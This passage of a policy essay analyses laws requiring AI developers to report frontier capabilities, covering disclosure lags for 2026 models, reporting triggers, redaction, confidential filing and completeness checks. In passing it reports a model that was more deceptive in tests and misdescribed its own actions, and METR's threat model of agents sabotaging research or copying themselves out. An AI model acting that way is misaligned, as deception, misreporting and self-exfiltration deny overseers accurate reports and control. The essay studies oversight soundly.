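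The report leaves out the model's design, training data, algorithms and total training compute. It also leaves out why progress sped up, the kind of information Anthropic removed from METR's report. A rival would learn that a model of this ability is possible and roughly when Example Labs finished it, but not how to build one.

The entry for other systems matters most for detecting a secret project and is the hardest to verify. If Example Labs had a stronger model that only a dozen people knew about, every other line in the report could still be true.

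## How long a system can stay undisclosed

The report on Model K would be more useful to Congress in March, when Example Labs finished training the model, than in December, when the company might already have built its successor. A reporting rule therefore needs a deadline tied to a release, the start of internal use, a test result or a calendar date.

Without a rule, developers choose when to disclose a system. Kokotajlo guessed that they usually took three to nine months, but he offered no data. His post had been in his drafts for a year when the AI Futures Project published it, so the guess may describe 2024 better than 2025.

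### Disclosure lags in 2026

Four systems from 2026 allow only a rough check on that guess, because companies seldom publish the date their staff began using a model. One possible source is the *system card*, the document about a model's abilities and safety tests that a developer usually publishes at launch. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model with exceptional hacking skills, gives 24 February as the day an early version became available inside the company. The internal deployment section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the safeguards but not when use began.

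| System | Internal use began | First public account of its abilities | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February 2026 | 7 April 2026, in the system card | Selected partners only |
| GPT-6 Astra | Unknown | By 1 August 2026 (mathematics); 7 August (hacking) | 3 September 2026, in stages |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Unknown | 28 September 2026, when OpenAI shelved it | None; OpenAI had planned one for October |
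| Unnamed OpenAI model behind 722 mathematics manuscripts | Unknown | September 2026 (first claims); 6 October (manuscripts) | None by 7 October 2026 |

Only Mythos Preview yields a lag. Anthropic's staff had the model for 42 days before the company published its system card, which is less than half the low end of Kokotajlo's range. The full lag was longer, because the capability existed before staff could use it. Anthropic saw early signs during training that the model would be very strong, and for the first time it held a 24-hour alignment review before letting staff use a model widely. It had also never before published a system card for a model without putting that model on general sale. Outside partners were getting access, so word would probably have spread even without the card. The general public had to wait for a later model, Fable 5, which has extra safeguards that block high-risk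 work in biology and cybersecurity.

For Astra, we can measure only the time between disclosure and release. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented results on ten long-standing problems. On 1 August, 33 days before Astra's release, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) wrote about the results and quoted OpenAI's description of the model as an internal version of its "next major model", Astra. Astra must have existed for some time by then, but we don't know how long.

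GPT-6.1 Astra became public knowledge because OpenAI cancelled its launch. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests and sometimes inaccurately described what it had done. If OpenAI had intended the model only for its own staff, it would have had no launch to cancel and might have had nothing to announce.

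The mathematics model may have had the shortest lag of the four. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that OpenAI claimed in September to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, and later that month claimed to have solved more than 100 other open problems in less than a month of training. If so, the public heard of this ability within weeks. The evidence came later. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* noted that mathematicians had not independently verified many of the results and that OpenAI had not disclosed the model's name.

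These cases do not refute Kokotajlo, because the table includes only systems that have been disclosed and is therefore biased towards short lags. If a company has had a much stronger model since the spring and has told nobody, that model is not in the table.

Companies also have more reason to announce a model's successes quickly than its failures. OpenAI has repeatedly publicised its unreleased models' work in mathematics, which is good advertising. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) appeared in February with an internal model's attempts at ten research-level problems, and in May OpenAI (2026) announced that a model had disproved a geometry conjecture from 1946. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, describes an unreleased model, trained for long tasks, that misbehaved in ways the company's tests had not anticipated. By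 the time OpenAI published this, it had already withdrawn the model from staff, built new tests and monitoring, and restored limited access.

People also learn much less from early news about one ability than they would from a capability report. Readers of the 722 manuscripts can learn a good deal about the model's mathematical ability, but not how well it hacks or how much of OpenAI's own research it does.

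### Reports due at release

Public release is the most convenient trigger for a report because developers already test a model and publish a system card around its launch. A legislator could add requirements to that process.

Launches are already rushed and complicated, and staff are under heavy pressure to finish anything that blocks a launch, even if quality suffers. If a capability report were required before launch, they would probably rush it, and safety researchers would drop more useful work to help.

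Release is also a poor marker of when danger begins, since much of the risk comes from what a model does inside the company. A law that requires evidence only at release implies that a model is safe until then. People who know this is false may still begin to act as if it were true, because their deadlines are tied to release.

The main weakness of requiring reports only at release, as a safeguard against secret projects, is that a developer doesn't have to report on a model it never releases. If general release had been the only trigger in 2026, OpenAI would have had to report on GPT-6 Astra, but no report would have been required on Mythos Preview, GPT-6.1 Astra or, as of early October, the mathematics model. This omission matters most when the internal model is far ahead of the public one, for example by more than a year of progress at the 2025 rate, and when the company's engineers mostly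 manage teams of AI agents.

Careful drafting would narrow the gap a little. If access for selected partners counted as release, the rule would have covered Mythos Preview. The definition of release also matters for staged launches. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), Astra went first to a limited set of organisations, with paying ChatGPT customers due to follow in the coming days. A law could count its deadlines from the day the first outside user gets access.

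A reporting requirement would also have to say how soon after release the report is due. Companies had promised the Biden White House to publish reports on all significant new public models. Transformer found that Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing its safety results, and that OpenAI never published a system card for GPT-4.1. Some people defended Google by arguing that the promise did not require companies to publish the report at the same time as the model.

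A reporting duty tied to release might even encourage secrecy. If a developer has to assess a model's risks and publish the results only when it releases the model, it can avoid the work, the delay and any embarrassment by keeping the model for itself. This might persuade a company not to release its best system if it is unsure whether to do so and already gains a great deal from using the system internally.

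None of the 2026 cases shows a company withholding a model to avoid reporting on it. Anthropic wrote that its Responsible Scaling Policy, which contains its own reporting duties, did not require it to withhold Mythos Preview, and cited the model's hacking skills as the main reason for doing so. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of how the model behaved. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported the launch of GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 50 days after the cancellation. A report costs little compared with the revenue from a leading model, so a rule that required only disclosure would probably discourage few releases. A rule that also required the developer to pass a safety test before release might discourage more. In either case, the incentive to withhold a model disappears if the developer must file the same report on a model it keeps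 as on a model it sells.

### Reports due at internal deployment

The case for an earlier trigger is that a model can cause harm even if its developer never releases it. According to METR, thieves could steal the model, employees could misuse it for ideological or practical reasons, and AI agents could sabotage research or copy themselves out of the company's computers. METR compares this with research on dangerous pathogens, where society demands strong security long before anyone deploys a product. It wants developers to test for dangerous capabilities before wide internal use at the latest, and to disclose their policies for handling those capabilities, even for models that are not public.

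Requiring developers to publish a report before their staff start using a model would put the pressure of a launch on internal deployment, which happens earlier and probably more often. Companies train and deploy models internally in increasingly complicated ways, so lawmakers would have to specify which version counts. Companies would also resist having to publicly disclose every unreleased model, especially if their rivals didn't have to.

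The cases from 2026 support the worry about complexity. Anthropic's date of 24 February refers to the first early version of Mythos Preview, not the version it later described in the card. OpenAI now restricts the use of new Astra models for an initial period before making them broadly available to staff as coding agents. The mathematics model is harder to classify. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the model's results came from an evaluation in which OpenAI gave it about 4,000 problems. OpenAI could fairly have said that it was testing the model, not deploying it, even though the tests produced hundreds of publishable results. To cover such a model, the law would have to define internal deployment as any use, including tests, whose output the company later exploits.

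Finding the date has become easier, though. Anthropic had its 24-hour review, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes alignment checks that block internal use until a model has gone through them. A company with a checkpoint like this knows what day each model cleared it. The law could require the report within two months of that day. Staff could then use the model while they wrote the report, which would remove most of the rush, but the report would come too late to prevent an accident in the first weeks.

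### Reports due at a capability threshold

Thresholds have produced the quickest disclosure so far. In early August 2026, OpenAI's tests showed that Astra had made large advances in coding and hacking. On the night of 6 August, the company concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, and the next day it published *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), which contained no test scores. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, gave some scores and confirmed that the model had reached Critical. Astra had scored 100% on a test of writing attacks for known software flaws, and in a newer version of the test it had found and used two previously unknown flaws.

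The public learned of Astra's most dangerous skill 27 days before the release. That is close to what Wildeford asked for in 2025, when he told Transformer that people deserve to hear about a capability sooner after a company notices it, so that they can prepare. OpenAI gave this notice voluntarily, but a law could require it.

But a developer can cross each threshold only once. Critical is the top of OpenAI's scale, so a later model could be far better at hacking than Astra without reaching a new level, and a rule based on the scale would require no further notice. A model could also improve greatly between High and Critical without triggering a report, and it is difficult to write finer levels before anyone knows which abilities will matter. A law could instead require a report whenever an internal model is "far more capable" than the public ones, but a company could interpret that phrase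 very loosely before anyone called it a violation.

OpenAI announced Astra's ability soon after tests revealed it, but we can't tell from this how long Astra had the ability before then.

### Reports due on a fixed calendar

Quarterly reports avoid several of these problems. Product releases don't have to wait for them, so nobody has to rush a report to release a model. They are also due in quarters when the company has released nothing.

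A workable rule would have each report cover the developer's public models and any clearly more capable unreleased model that staff have used for longer than a set period, such as a month. The law could limit this to models above some absolute level of ability, which would save effort if outsiders trusted the test for that level. It could also allow a delay before publication. A few months is probably acceptable at the present pace of AI progress, because it gives the company time to decide what to disclose and makes the report less likely to reveal its next product. METR also accepts some delay. It notes that people who responsibly disclose software flaws don't announce them on the day of discovery, and that keeping a model's existence quiet gives some protection against theft.

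Under quarterly reporting, a model can do harm before the report on it is due. A company in effect uses results from its last model as evidence about the safety of the next. That is reasonable if models improve slowly and steadily and its safeguards have a margin, ideally enough to cover any model it might plausibly train in the next six months. If automated research greatly sped up progress, companies could not keep such a margin, and the reports would have to come more often.

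A model can come into use between Anthropic's periodic risk reports. The most capable model in the company's February 2026 report was Claude Opus 4.6, and its staff began using Mythos Preview on February 24. Anthropic's policy requires an update if it releases a significantly more capable model, and it supplied one in the April card. But that clause would not have required an update if Anthropic had kept Mythos Preview internal. A law could close this gap by requiring an update after a fixed period of internal use.

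### How much progress a lag can hide

A lag matters more when capabilities grow faster. Suppose that some measure of capability, such as the time horizon, doubles every D months. If the public is L months behind, the newest internal system is ahead of the public record by a factor of:

2^(L/D)

The table applies this to several lags. A doubling time of four months is fairly fast, and a doubling time of one month represents the much faster progress that might follow full automation of AI research.

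| Lag | Hidden factor if D = 4 months | Hidden factor if D = 1 month |
|---|---|---|
| 42 days (Mythos Preview) | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| 3 months | 1.7 | 8 |
| 5 months | 2.4 | 32 |
| 9 months | 4.8 | 512 |

Even the longest lag in Kokotajlo's range would hide less than a fivefold improvement at the slower rate. At the faster rate, a nine-month lag would make the public record nearly useless for judging what the company has.

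A reporting law also permits some delay. For example, a rule might exempt a model for its first month of internal use, set a cut-off at the end of each quarter, and give developers one month after the cut-off to file. In the worst case, the exemption ends just after a cut-off, and the next one is three months away. The developer can then lawfully keep the model secret for 1 + 3 + 1 = 5 months, long enough for time horizons to grow by a factor of 2.4 if D is four months, or 32 if D is one month. If the time horizon on the public record is eight hours, the developer might have a system with a horizon of 19 hours in the first case and 256 hours, or more than six working weeks, in the second.

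Mythos Preview's report would have been due sooner than in the worst case. The model's exemption would have ended on 24 March, before the 31 March cut-off, so the deadline would have been 30 April. Anthropic published its card 23 days before that without any such law. If internal use had begun six days later, on 2 March, the exemption would have ended on 2 April, after the cut-off, and the report would not have been due until 30 July. A company could time its internal use to gain those three extra months of secrecy. Counting the deadline from each model's first internal use would prevent this. With the two months suggested above, the hidden factor would be at most 1.4 at the slower rate and 4 at the faster one.

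Monthly reporting would reduce the longest time a system can stay undisclosed only from five months to three. The wait for a cut-off would fall from three months to one, but the exemption and the filing period would still take a month each. Over three months, undisclosed growth could reach a factor of 1.7 at the slower rate and 8 at the faster one. Cutting the exemption and the filing period to a week each would bring the total down to about a month and a half, and the factors to 1.3 and 2.8.

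To keep the hidden factor below two, the whole lag must be shorter than one doubling time. That is feasible if capabilities double every four months. If they double every month, the developer has no time for the kind of testing Example Labs did for Model K, which took 24 people five weeks. It would have to publish preliminary results or have AI systems do much of the testing.

The assumption of steady doubling is least reliable in the scenario that worries Kokotajlo. If the doubling time is four months for the first two months of a five-month lag, then drops to one month, the time horizon would grow by a factor of 2^(2/4 + 3/1), or about 11, during the lag. The old rate would have predicted a factor of 2.4. Progress could also stall, in which case very little would go undisclosed. A doubled time horizon also need not mean that a system is twice as useful or dangerous.

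An unreported change in the rate also misleads outsiders who extend the trend to allow for the lag. If they assume a doubling time of four months but it has actually been one month throughout a five-month lag, they will underestimate the newest system by a factor of about 13.

A law could try to deal with this by requiring monthly instead of quarterly reports when progress speeds up, but regulators would first learn of the speed-up from a quarterly report. If it began the day after a cut-off, they might not learn of it for four months, enough time for four doublings at the faster rate. The switch therefore needs a separate trigger, such as a duty to notify regulators within a week when the developer's own figures show the doubling time falling below an agreed number of months. Congress could set several such thresholds in advance, so that a developer whose progress kept accelerating would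 have to give notice more than once.

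## Who would see the reports

A reporting law has to specify who sees each quarterly report, because a developer could tell a regulator that its progress had sped up without telling the public. The law could require developers to publish their reports in full, or let them redact parts. A government institute could publish the information without naming the developer. Developers could also file their reports confidentially with the government, or share them with one another and with chosen experts.

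The table gives a rough judgement of which secret projects each arrangement would expose.

| Arrangement | A covered developer hides its best system | A developer and the executive branch keep the secret together | The project falls outside the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full publication | Sometimes: employees and rivals can compare the report with what they know | Yes, unless the developer breaks the law | No |
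| Publication with redactions | Sometimes, if the developer cannot redact a system's existence | Only if officials cannot order redactions | No |
| Anonymous publication through a government institute | Rarely: employees cannot tell which report is their company's | No, if the institute answers to the same officials | No |
| Confidential filing with the government | Sometimes, if examiners check the filing | No: the officials already know | No |
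| Sharing among companies and experts | Sometimes: rivals can judge whether a report is plausible | Only if the readers may speak to Congress or the public | No |

The last column is the same in every row because a project outside the rule files no reports. For projects the rule covers, it matters a great deal who can read the reports.

### Publication and redaction

American public companies already publish quarterly reports and announce important events on Form 8-K. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding AI incidents to that form and a permanent AI section to the annual report. It also proposes reversing changes made in 2012 that let large private firms avoid public reporting. But the proposal is meant for investors and covers material effects on the business, not abstract capabilities. A model used only by a company's own researchers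 might have no such effect until late in a secret project.

A company's own employees could also read a published capability report. Suppose an engineer at Example Labs, the invented company with the unreleased Model K, has heard of a stronger Model L. If the public report claims that no other system scores higher than Model K, she can see that the claim is false and has a specific violation to report. If Example Labs had filed the report confidentially, she would not know whether it had told the government about Model L. She might reasonably assume that it had, and say nothing.

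Redactions can remove this advantage. In their proposal for the Foundation for American Innovation, Ball and Kokotajlo allowed companies to redact their safety cases, because these would discuss internal models and might contain sensitive intellectual property. Redaction is sensible for a long technical document, but a capability report is short and nearly all of it would interest rivals. If the law let Example Labs remove anything commercially sensitive, the company could argue for removing the share of research that AI leads, how it divides its compute and even the existence of Model K. The engineer could not tell whether the redacted text mentioned Model L.

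A better rule would forbid companies from redacting the existence of each system, the date its internal use began, its scores, or how much of the company's research it does. Companies could still redact their methods, but they would have to mark each redaction and give a reason. Someone outside the company would read the full text and could restore anything the company had removed.

Redactions also need a deadline. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote in Planned Obsolescence that companies could redact whatever they chose from the information behind METR's Frontier Risk Report, so for months only a tiny group at METR could discuss all of it. When the group could talk to more people, many new considerations came up. Slow disputes over redactions therefore lengthen the disclosure lag and keep information from people who might notice a mistake.

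### Anonymous reports

Ball and Kokotajlo suggested that the federal AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), could announce a new capability without naming the developer. This would protect developers' reputations, so they might report sooner. CAISI already has some of the necessary contacts. According to CNA's *AI labs should pass safety review to get US government contracts*, by May 2026 it was reviewing some models under voluntary agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI.

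A developer that reports anonymously may still be identified, because so few companies are at the frontier. Rivals who follow each other's hiring and research would probably guess which company it was before the public did. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) notes that readers may also be able to infer a developer's identity from the tests it ran. The paper favors anonymous reports for other developers and outside experts, but would give the government the names.

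A bigger problem is that CAISI belongs to the executive branch. If the President wanted to keep a developer's AGI secret, he could tell CAISI not to publish the notice. The developer would have met its obligation by submitting the notice, and outsiders would not know there was a notice to ask for.

### Sharing with companies and experts

Kolt and colleagues, several of whom did the work at Google DeepMind, would give different readers different information. Only the government would receive details of current and planned training runs, including the model's design, data and compute. It would also learn where the developer expected people to use the model. Safety test results, reports of accidents and near misses, evidence of dangerous capabilities and descriptions of safeguards would go to the government, other participating developers, and independent experts in universities and civil society.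 Developers would have to contribute reports to receive any.

In their examples, a developer would tell only the government which biology papers and datasets it had used in training, but it would tell everyone in the scheme whether the model could help someone make a pandemic pathogen. In cybersecurity, only the government would receive a list of known flaws in the software used for training, which would greatly help a thief. Evidence that the model could write malware or copy itself would go to everyone in the scheme.

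An injured person might use a company's frank report against it in court, and Kolt and colleagues warn that a legal duty to disclose test results could deter some developers from testing rigorously. Where the law makes reporting compulsory, they would add a *safe harbour*, a provision that protects companies from liability arising from their participation. Environmental and financial regulation contain similar provisions. They would combine it with penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting, so that telling the truth would be safer than concealing it. Under a voluntary scheme, developers could instead pay a deposit when they join and get it back in stages if they take part in good faith.

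The safe harbour could be narrow or broad. Suppose Example Labs reports that Model K broke into a hospital's network during a test. A narrow provision might stop the hospital from using the report as evidence, but the hospital could still sue over the break-in. Under a broad one, the company might escape liability for the break-in just by reporting it. The narrow version seems enough. Capability reports need a safe harbour less than incident reports do, since a company that says its model is good at research is not admitting to any harm.

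Kolt and colleagues would share general information about model capabilities only with government. They would share information about dangerous capabilities more widely, including deception, long-term planning and power-seeking, but they do not name automated AI research. This leaves a gap in the scheme as a safeguard against secret AGI. Example Labs could tell its rivals that Model K might help someone build a weapon, but tell only officials that AI led 41% of the company's research. Lawmakers could close the gap by adding automated AI research to the shared list.

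Rival companies would make unusually good readers, because they have the expertise to recognise an implausible report and a motive to expose a reckless competitor. But Kokotajlo et al.'s AI 2040 transparency plan points out that each company also has a reason to resist rules for the whole industry. Rivals might quickly report one company's false figures but say little about a dangerous practice they all shared. The independent experts would matter most for those shared dangers. The law would have to explicitly allow them to take what they learn to Congress, or the executive branch could hold them to secrecy too.

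Kolt and colleagues say a government body that receives reports must keep information secure, understand the technology, have the authority and resources to respond, and be independent enough to respond impartially. In Kokotajlo's scenario, the government might meet the first three conditions but not the last.

### Confidential filing with the government

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, contains the most developed proposal for confidential filing. It would apply to developers that had begun or completed a training run of at least 10²⁶ computing operations and had spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Each would file a quarterly report on how far it had automated its AI research, and report any material change within four business days of discovering it. The group borrowed this timetable from the Securities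 and Exchange Commission, where companies' filings are public, but the AI reports would be confidential and exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, the law under which people can request government documents.

The filings would contain more than most companies now publish. Developers would report the share of compute they gave to autonomous AI work in each category of research, and the share of that work a person had examined. Their own estimates, such as how many hours of human research the AI had replaced, would only supplement these figures. They would also have to show that supervisors had the time and information to check the AI's work and could intervene before the company used it. Government examiners, modelled on the teams that the Federal Reserve keeps at the largest banks, would inspect each developer's safety practices. A suspicious filing could lead to an examination of the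 developer's internal records.

Americans for Responsible Innovation would still have companies publish a good deal, including their safety frameworks, system cards at release and regular risk reports. The public would also get summaries of the filings on safety, evaluation and oversight, plus an annual report combining all the developers' figures, but not each company's figures for research automation. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in October, in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, that the group's framework would give the federal government a closer look at AI's role in developing new models.

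There are good reasons to keep some of this confidential. Thieves could use a detailed filing to identify which model was worth stealing, and rivals could use figures on how a company divides its compute to infer which research it expects to succeed. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes publishing summaries only on safety and oversight, because that material is less commercially sensitive and more useful to the public.

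Confidential reports may also be franker. A company that expects journalists and shareholders to read its report will probably have lawyers remove any doubts it isn't legally required to disclose. In private, an official can ask what went wrong and get a proper answer. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, wants talks between companies and government to be "candid and comprehensive", according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). He leads the Super Intelligence Force, a federal task force created in October 2026 that is considering mandatory incident reports.

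The argument that companies would be franker in confidential reports is strongest for accidents, failed safeguards and staff members' doubts, which are easy to leave out or describe vaguely. It is weaker for benchmark scores and the share of work that is automated. If the law specifies the test and how results are reported, a company has few ways to be less frank in public without stating something false.

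Americans for Responsible Innovation would encourage frankness without a broad safe harbour. Developers would face no penalty for a truthful disclosure alone, and those that corrected their own errors in good faith would have protection. Developers would still face penalties for knowingly making false statements, and complying with the rules would not shield them from lawsuits over harm.

### If the executive branch keeps the secret

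Suppose AI leads 80% of the research at Example Labs and 30% at each of four rivals. Under the rules that Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes, Example Labs could file its figure truthfully and the President could decide that nobody else should know it. The annual report could then give only the average, 40%, and readers would not know that one company was far ahead.

The other safeguards in the proposal would not help much. The group would let senior officials halt a dangerous project in an emergency, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, so a judge would see the evidence only if officials wanted to stop the project. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, would review the system before the law expired, but the law would run for nine years. The proposal would protect whistleblowers who disclosed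 violations, but in this case there would be no violation.

Confidential filing might even help the leaders of a secret project. Kokotajlo expects them to brief the President for their own protection, and a mandatory confidential filing would serve as that briefing. In his post for the AI Futures Project, he adds that the White House could help the project prevent leaks and discredit any that happened. He doubts that any other part of the government could shut the project down without the President's approval.

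Confidential filing still has some use. If a developer is keeping the secret without the government's help, examiners with access to its records have a better chance of finding the hidden system than a member of the public with a one-page report. Filing also means that more officials know about a project, and any of them might object to it or leak it. To keep a project secret, the President would need the cooperation of the examiners and their superiors, or would have to keep them away from the file. But this safeguard depends on those officials disobeying him when the law would be on his side.

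Events in 2026 give some reason to doubt that the executive branch would volunteer what it knew. On 13 October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that the administration had still not published its framework for reviewing new models, and that it was unclear which models the framework covered or who had access to it. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported that more than two dozen organisations had asked for its release. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants filings to be confidential, made that request in its *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), so it wants the rules for those filings to be public. Its position is consistent, but public rules would not have revealed the 80% figure.

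In another case from 2026, the executive branch used its power against a developer. According to Faegre Drinker (2026), a law firm, a federal court in California ruled in August that the Defense Department had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic. The department had labelled the company a supply chain risk because it insisted on safeguards against the use of its models in fully autonomous lethal weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. A company that has seen this may not be frank with officials, even in confidence. The ruling also shows that a court can restrain the executive, but the court could act because Anthropic sued. A developer that was willingly sharing a secret with the President would have no reason to sue.

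Public reports would reach people who do not depend on either party to the secret, including independent experts who could look for mistakes in the company's reasoning. Kokotajlo recalls that some physicists on the Manhattan Project worried that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere, made calculations, argued for a while and concluded that it was safe. He expects arguments with similar stakes inside an AGI project, with fewer calculations and more speculation. Having more than a few dozen people check those arguments would help.

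Other decisions about AGI are not technical. Kokotajlo asks whether a company's lawyers should be able to use it to defeat lawsuits, and whether its security staff should use it to identify employees who are leaking. Legislators and voters have as much right to an opinion on these questions as AI researchers, but they need to know that the system exists. Ball and Kokotajlo warned that a public without this information could support clueless laws or fail to act when necessary. Anyone seeking to challenge the project in court would need the same information.

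Security is a weaker objection to publishing capability reports than to publishing methods. Kokotajlo thinks that project leaders and the executive branch will exaggerate the security risk. He expects China's spies to learn most of the content anyway, and he doubts that a company's safety arguments would help anyone build AGI faster. His argument is convincing for a major power, but less so for criminals and small states, which have fewer spies. A report should therefore leave out details they could use directly, such as unfixed software flaws that a model has found.

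The two sides want different documents, and a law could require both. Developers would publish a short report on each system's capabilities, without waiting for an official's approval, and file a longer account of their research with the government. If the government wanted something removed from the short report on security grounds, congressional committee members from both parties could receive the full version the same day. The annual report could also give the highest automation figure next to the average, without naming the company, so that readers would have seen 80% as well as 40%.

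Public reporting would make it harder for a developer and the President to keep a secret together, because the developer would have to publish a false report or none at all. It would not stop a developer that was willing to do that and had the President's promise that nobody would prosecute.

### The options in *AI 2040: Plan A*

In July 2026, Kokotajlo and his co-authors considered much more openness. Their Plan A is an agreement under which the United States and China regulate frontier AI together, and its accompanying transparency plan compares four options. Their estimates of leaks, which they call very rough, are for algorithmic advances, meaning better methods of building AI.

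| Option | Who could see the research | Estimated share of algorithmic advances that would leak |
|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Everyone, almost immediately | 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Researchers and auditors at the secure site; others see redacted reports | 47% |
| Algorithmic security | Only researchers and auditors who stay on site and cannot communicate with outsiders | 14% |
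| A ban on large-scale AI research | Nobody, since the research would stop | No estimate |

Under total research transparency, outsiders could pay to run their own experiments on unfinished models. Model weights and some training data would stay secret. To make the weights harder to steal, the research data centres would send out only about one megabyte per second, and a public database would keep a copy of everything they sent. At that speed, a thief using the whole connection would need about 12 days to copy a trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter.

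Filtered transparency is closest to a law that allows redactions. American and Chinese auditors would work inside the secure site, and both sides would have to approve any report before it left. Algorithmic security would keep the people inside as well. The weights of finished models could move to the data centres that serve customers, but reports would be too risky to release because someone might hide parts of a model's weights in them. Governments would enforce the ban on large-scale research through declarations of compute and physical inspections. The ban belongs to a stricter alternative called Plan S, since Plan A allows companies to train new models.

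The estimates suggest that redaction protects methods less than one might expect. Filtered transparency would still leak 47% of advances, mainly because researchers could memorise an algorithm and leave with it. Publishing almost everything would add only another 20 percentage points. To cut leaks to 14%, the project would have to stop its researchers from leaving. Kokotajlo and his co-authors say that they are not security experts, and would like experts to forecast the leaks, including how quickly they would happen. A method that leaks after two years is much less useful to a rival than one that appears online the same day. We can also infer little from these percentages about capability reports, which need not contain any methods.

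They choose total research transparency because they worry more about bad regulation than about the covert projects that leaked algorithms would help. If only a few officials could see the research, the only other experts with access to it would work for the companies those officials regulated. With open research, anyone could write a risk analysis, and outside researchers could study alignment on the newest models. A forbidden training run would also be much harder to hide from the public than from a small team of overstretched auditors. Companies would have less reason to race for better algorithms because they could not keep them to themselves.

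The plan also concedes that a company that had to publish every experiment might avoid research into its models' misbehaviour, because it could not keep an embarrassing result private. This supports the case for confidentiality, since under filtered transparency only auditors and other companies would see the result. The problem resembles the one Kolt and colleagues identified in compulsory test results, and a safe harbour would not solve it, because the company would fear bad publicity as well as lawsuits.

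As Kokotajlo and his co-authors expect, the leading companies and much of the executive branch would probably oppose total research transparency, even if it is the best option. Planned Obsolescence explains that the companies would have to give up extremely valuable intellectual property, and the United States much of its lead over China. Cotra likes the idea but thinks a more limited system based on third-party audits is the most likely result. She adds that anything less than total transparency would make it harder to know whether we can trust powerful AI systems.

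The United States might also have to start without China. Kokotajlo told Lawfare in August 2026 that he partly regretted a scenario in which nothing important happens before the two countries reach a deal, because serious domestic rules might come first and make the deal easier. Without China, filtered transparency would lose the protection of Chinese auditors, who in Plan A work inside American data centres and would know about a project that the White House wanted to hide. If only American officials approved the reports, they could remove any mention of such a project.

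Audited reporting has the same weakness if the auditors report only to the executive branch or need its permission to publish. The law could give them the right to publish their conclusions about an AI system's existence and capabilities without the consent of the company or the government. Either could still ask the auditors to remove methods and security details, with a short deadline and a public note of what had been left out.

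## Checking that nothing has been left out

An auditor's right to publish is of little use if the auditor doesn't know what is missing. Most of Example Labs' report on Model K would be easy to check. Auditors could rerun the 400 benchmark problems to see whether the model still scored 58%, or do their own ratings of a sample of the work records. These checks test *correctness*, meaning whether what the company reported is true. But the company also stated that it had no system with higher scores, which raises the question of *completeness*, meaning whether it left out anything it should have reported.

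Completeness is harder to check because the auditor has to look at everything the company did not point to. No search can prove the company's statement, although finding a single hidden model would disprove it. A search that finds nothing is reassuring only if it would probably have found a hidden model had there been one. Suppose outsiders think there is a 10% chance that Example Labs is hiding a stronger model. If auditors find nothing using a search that would detect such a model half the time, the chance falls only to about 5%. If the search would detect it nine times out of ten, the chance falls to about 1%. Rerunning Model K's benchmarks, however carefully, would leave the chance at 10% because it would not reveal other models.

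### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Nuclear inspectors have also faced the problem of incomplete declarations. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Iraq had agreed to declare all its nuclear material, and during the 1980s IAEA inspectors regularly visited the declared sites and found the declared material in place. After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider access, and they discovered a large undeclared programme to enrich uranium for a bomb. Some of the work had taken place in buildings Iraq had not shown inspectors at Tuwaitha, a research complex the IAEA had been visiting for years.

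The IAEA could already ask for a special inspection of an undeclared site, but it needed a reason to suspect that one existed, and it got most of its information about Iraq from Iraq itself. In 1997 its board approved the Additional Protocol, which countries can add to their existing agreements. A country that accepts it must also declare its uranium mines, its factories for centrifuge parts, its exports of specialised equipment, and even research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit any building on a nuclear site, sometimes at two hours' notice, and take swabs that may pick up microscopic traces of enriched uranium.

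The extra declarations make lying harder. A country that hides an enrichment plant must also explain where the centrifuge parts went, and its explanation has to match the records of the countries that sold them. A rule on capability reporting could likewise require developers to report information about what surrounds a model, such as computing power, staff and internal permissions. A company that left out its best system would then have to falsify several other records.

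The comparison with nuclear inspections fails in some important ways. Enriching uranium requires an unusual industrial plant and leaves physical traces, whereas a secret model is a set of files that runs on the same chips as the public one. Inspectors can weigh uranium and check whether the amounts add up, but nobody can do that with capability. A company could also turn a reported model into a much stronger system by improving the software around it, without training anything new. The IAEA gets its powers from treaties and answers to its member governments, while the people who now examine AI companies work under contracts that those companies can decline to renew.

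In one respect, AI companies are worse placed to keep secrets than Iraq was, because their employees can resign, move to a rival and talk to journalists, which Iraqi scientists could not safely do. Insiders mattered even in Iraq. Hussein Kamel, who had run the country's weapons programmes, defected to Jordan four years into the wider inspections, and Iraq then admitted that in 1990 it had begun a crash effort to make a bomb from reactor fuel under IAEA safeguards.

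### Employees who know

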